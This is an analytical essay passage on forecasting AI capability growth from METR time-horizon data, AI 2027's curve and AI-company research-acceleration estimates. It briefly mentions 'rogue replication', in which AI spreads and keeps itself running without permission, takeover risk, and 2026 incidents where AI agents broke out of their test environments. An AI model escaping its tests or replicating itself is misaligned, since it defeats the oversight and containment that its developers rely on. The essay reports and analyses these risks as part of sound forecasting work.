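| Each doubling takes | First four doublings | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 520 days | never |
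| 5% less | 482 days | 7.1 years |
| 10% less | 447 days | 3.6 years |
| 15% less | 414 days | 2.4 years |

After a 16-fold rise in the horizon, the fastest and slowest of these curves are only 106 days apart. An error of a factor of two in a single model's horizon corresponds to 130 days. The data therefore barely constrain the percentage, even though the forecast date depends almost entirely on it.

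*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* confirms this by fitting four shapes of curve to METR's actual results, which all four matched equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. If it bends upward as a quadratic, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. Each range assumes that its curve has the correct shape, so neither accounts for uncertainty about the shape.

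In August 2025 the predicted upward bend did not seem to be happening. In the discussion that tdo (2025) started in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that AI 2027's curve reached a horizon of four hours at the end of that year. GPT-5, just released, had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, and the commenter could not see how any model would do eight times better within months. Another noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, stood at 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month.

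Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reached a similar view in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but it had not, and he saw no very large jumps. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, so progress had sped up by around half.

The commenter was right about 2025. But in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours, only a few months behind the curve, and Opus 4.6 reached Greenblatt's eight-hour figure six months after he wrote. Anyone who had dismissed the curve in August because of one model would have been more surprised by the spring results than the people who drew it.

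Since then the curve has again risen above estimates of what models can do. It predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks several months long, while estimates based on other measures of ability put the best models at hours or days. Benjamin Todd, who founded the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR can check the conversion.

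### Task lengths inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents perform on work from the companies' own researchers. Ramez Naam uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's horizons are a poor guide to real research. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible or ambiguous requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's benchmark with Epoch AI's capability index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By his estimates, AI 2027's original curve is more than 100 times too high.

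A constant gap would matter little for a steep line, because a factor of 100 is under seven doublings, or about 20 months at 89 days each. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark or the scenario would imply.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also allow a look at the other success rate. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we assume METR's formula and use the middle of each range, these four percentages give a rough horizon for March and another for October.

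| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, though it relies on extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. His conclusion holds for the 80% row. In the other row, the horizon started much lower than METR's but doubled every five months, close to METR's pace. Agents at OpenAI became far better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. METR's earlier figures for Opus 4.6 had shown signs of the same pattern.

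Which row matters depends on how the agent is used. A researcher who can recognise a good result may accept an agent that fails half the time and rerun it when it fails, but someone who lets it launch an expensive training run unchecked needs it to be more reliable. The average also combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running finished models.

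OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, and the company has reasons to present its products well. But its figures come from the work that forecasters of self-improving AI care about most, while METR chose its tasks partly because a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, where feedback is poor or the agent must seek out information. They also found that results on messy and clean tasks improved at similar rates, which fits the 50% row but not the 80% row.

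### How long a task is dangerous

Nobody has shown that a month-long task horizon is dangerous or that a week-long one is safe. Premise 3 looks easier to support here than it was for coal or computer operations because the horizon axis uses familiar units, hours and years. Kwa and colleagues chose one month when they asked how soon AI might automate much of software work. They mention weapons and AI that copies itself outside human control as reasons for measuring ability, but they don't give a number of hours for either.

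METR has come closest to using the horizon as a safety limit. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers the dangers of AI that automates AI research and of "rogue replication", in which AI spreads and keeps itself running without permission. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, was on trend. An on-trend result is reassuring only if the next few doublings are also safe, so the argument works for a limited time. Four more doublings would raise the horizon to about 43 hours, and at 89 days each they would take less than a year.

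By September 2026, METR was trying to judge whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten working days and five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of philosophical arguments to evaluate. The answer bears directly on the feared event of AI improving AI in a feedback loop, for which the time horizon was at best a stand-in.

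METR published its fullest answer on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), a commentary on the report, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. According to the commentary, the speed-up came several months earlier than AI 2027 had forecast. AI 2027 therefore overestimated task length but underestimated the speed of research, which task length was supposed to predict.

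Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who tentatively attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other resources but do not settle how much AI contributed. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which suggests that METR's finding did not simply reflect what people in the field already believed.

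The report changed many forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely in 2027 after all. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the level its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration", and that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2021 that people would see the acceleration coming, thought there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

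*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these updates, puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. It also points out that slight differences in acceleration greatly change the forecast dates. This is especially relevant to METR's doubling of pace, which comes from one comparison between two periods at one company. That is too little data to establish a trend, and the range is wide enough to include a modest speed-up.

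A simple model shows why premise 4, sudden danger, could still be true. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the time that research requires and does that work almost instantly. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), the same formula that gave the number of fissions in the Chicago pile. Research becomes twice as fast when AI takes over 50% of the time, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. If the share rose steadily, the speed of research would change little for years and then rise very steeply. METR's estimate, a factor of about two, is on the flat part of the curve.

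By the same formula, if people must still do a fifth of the work, the speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however long a task AI can do in the other four fifths. In November, METR tested models on work of that kind. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. This weakness may last because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, though training methods may change. The line of horizons can't show how large the remaining human share is, because METR built it mostly from tasks that a program can score.

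Ability is also only one cause of harm. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests, including the one at Hugging Face in July, depended partly on how people had set up the test environments, which capability curves don't measure.
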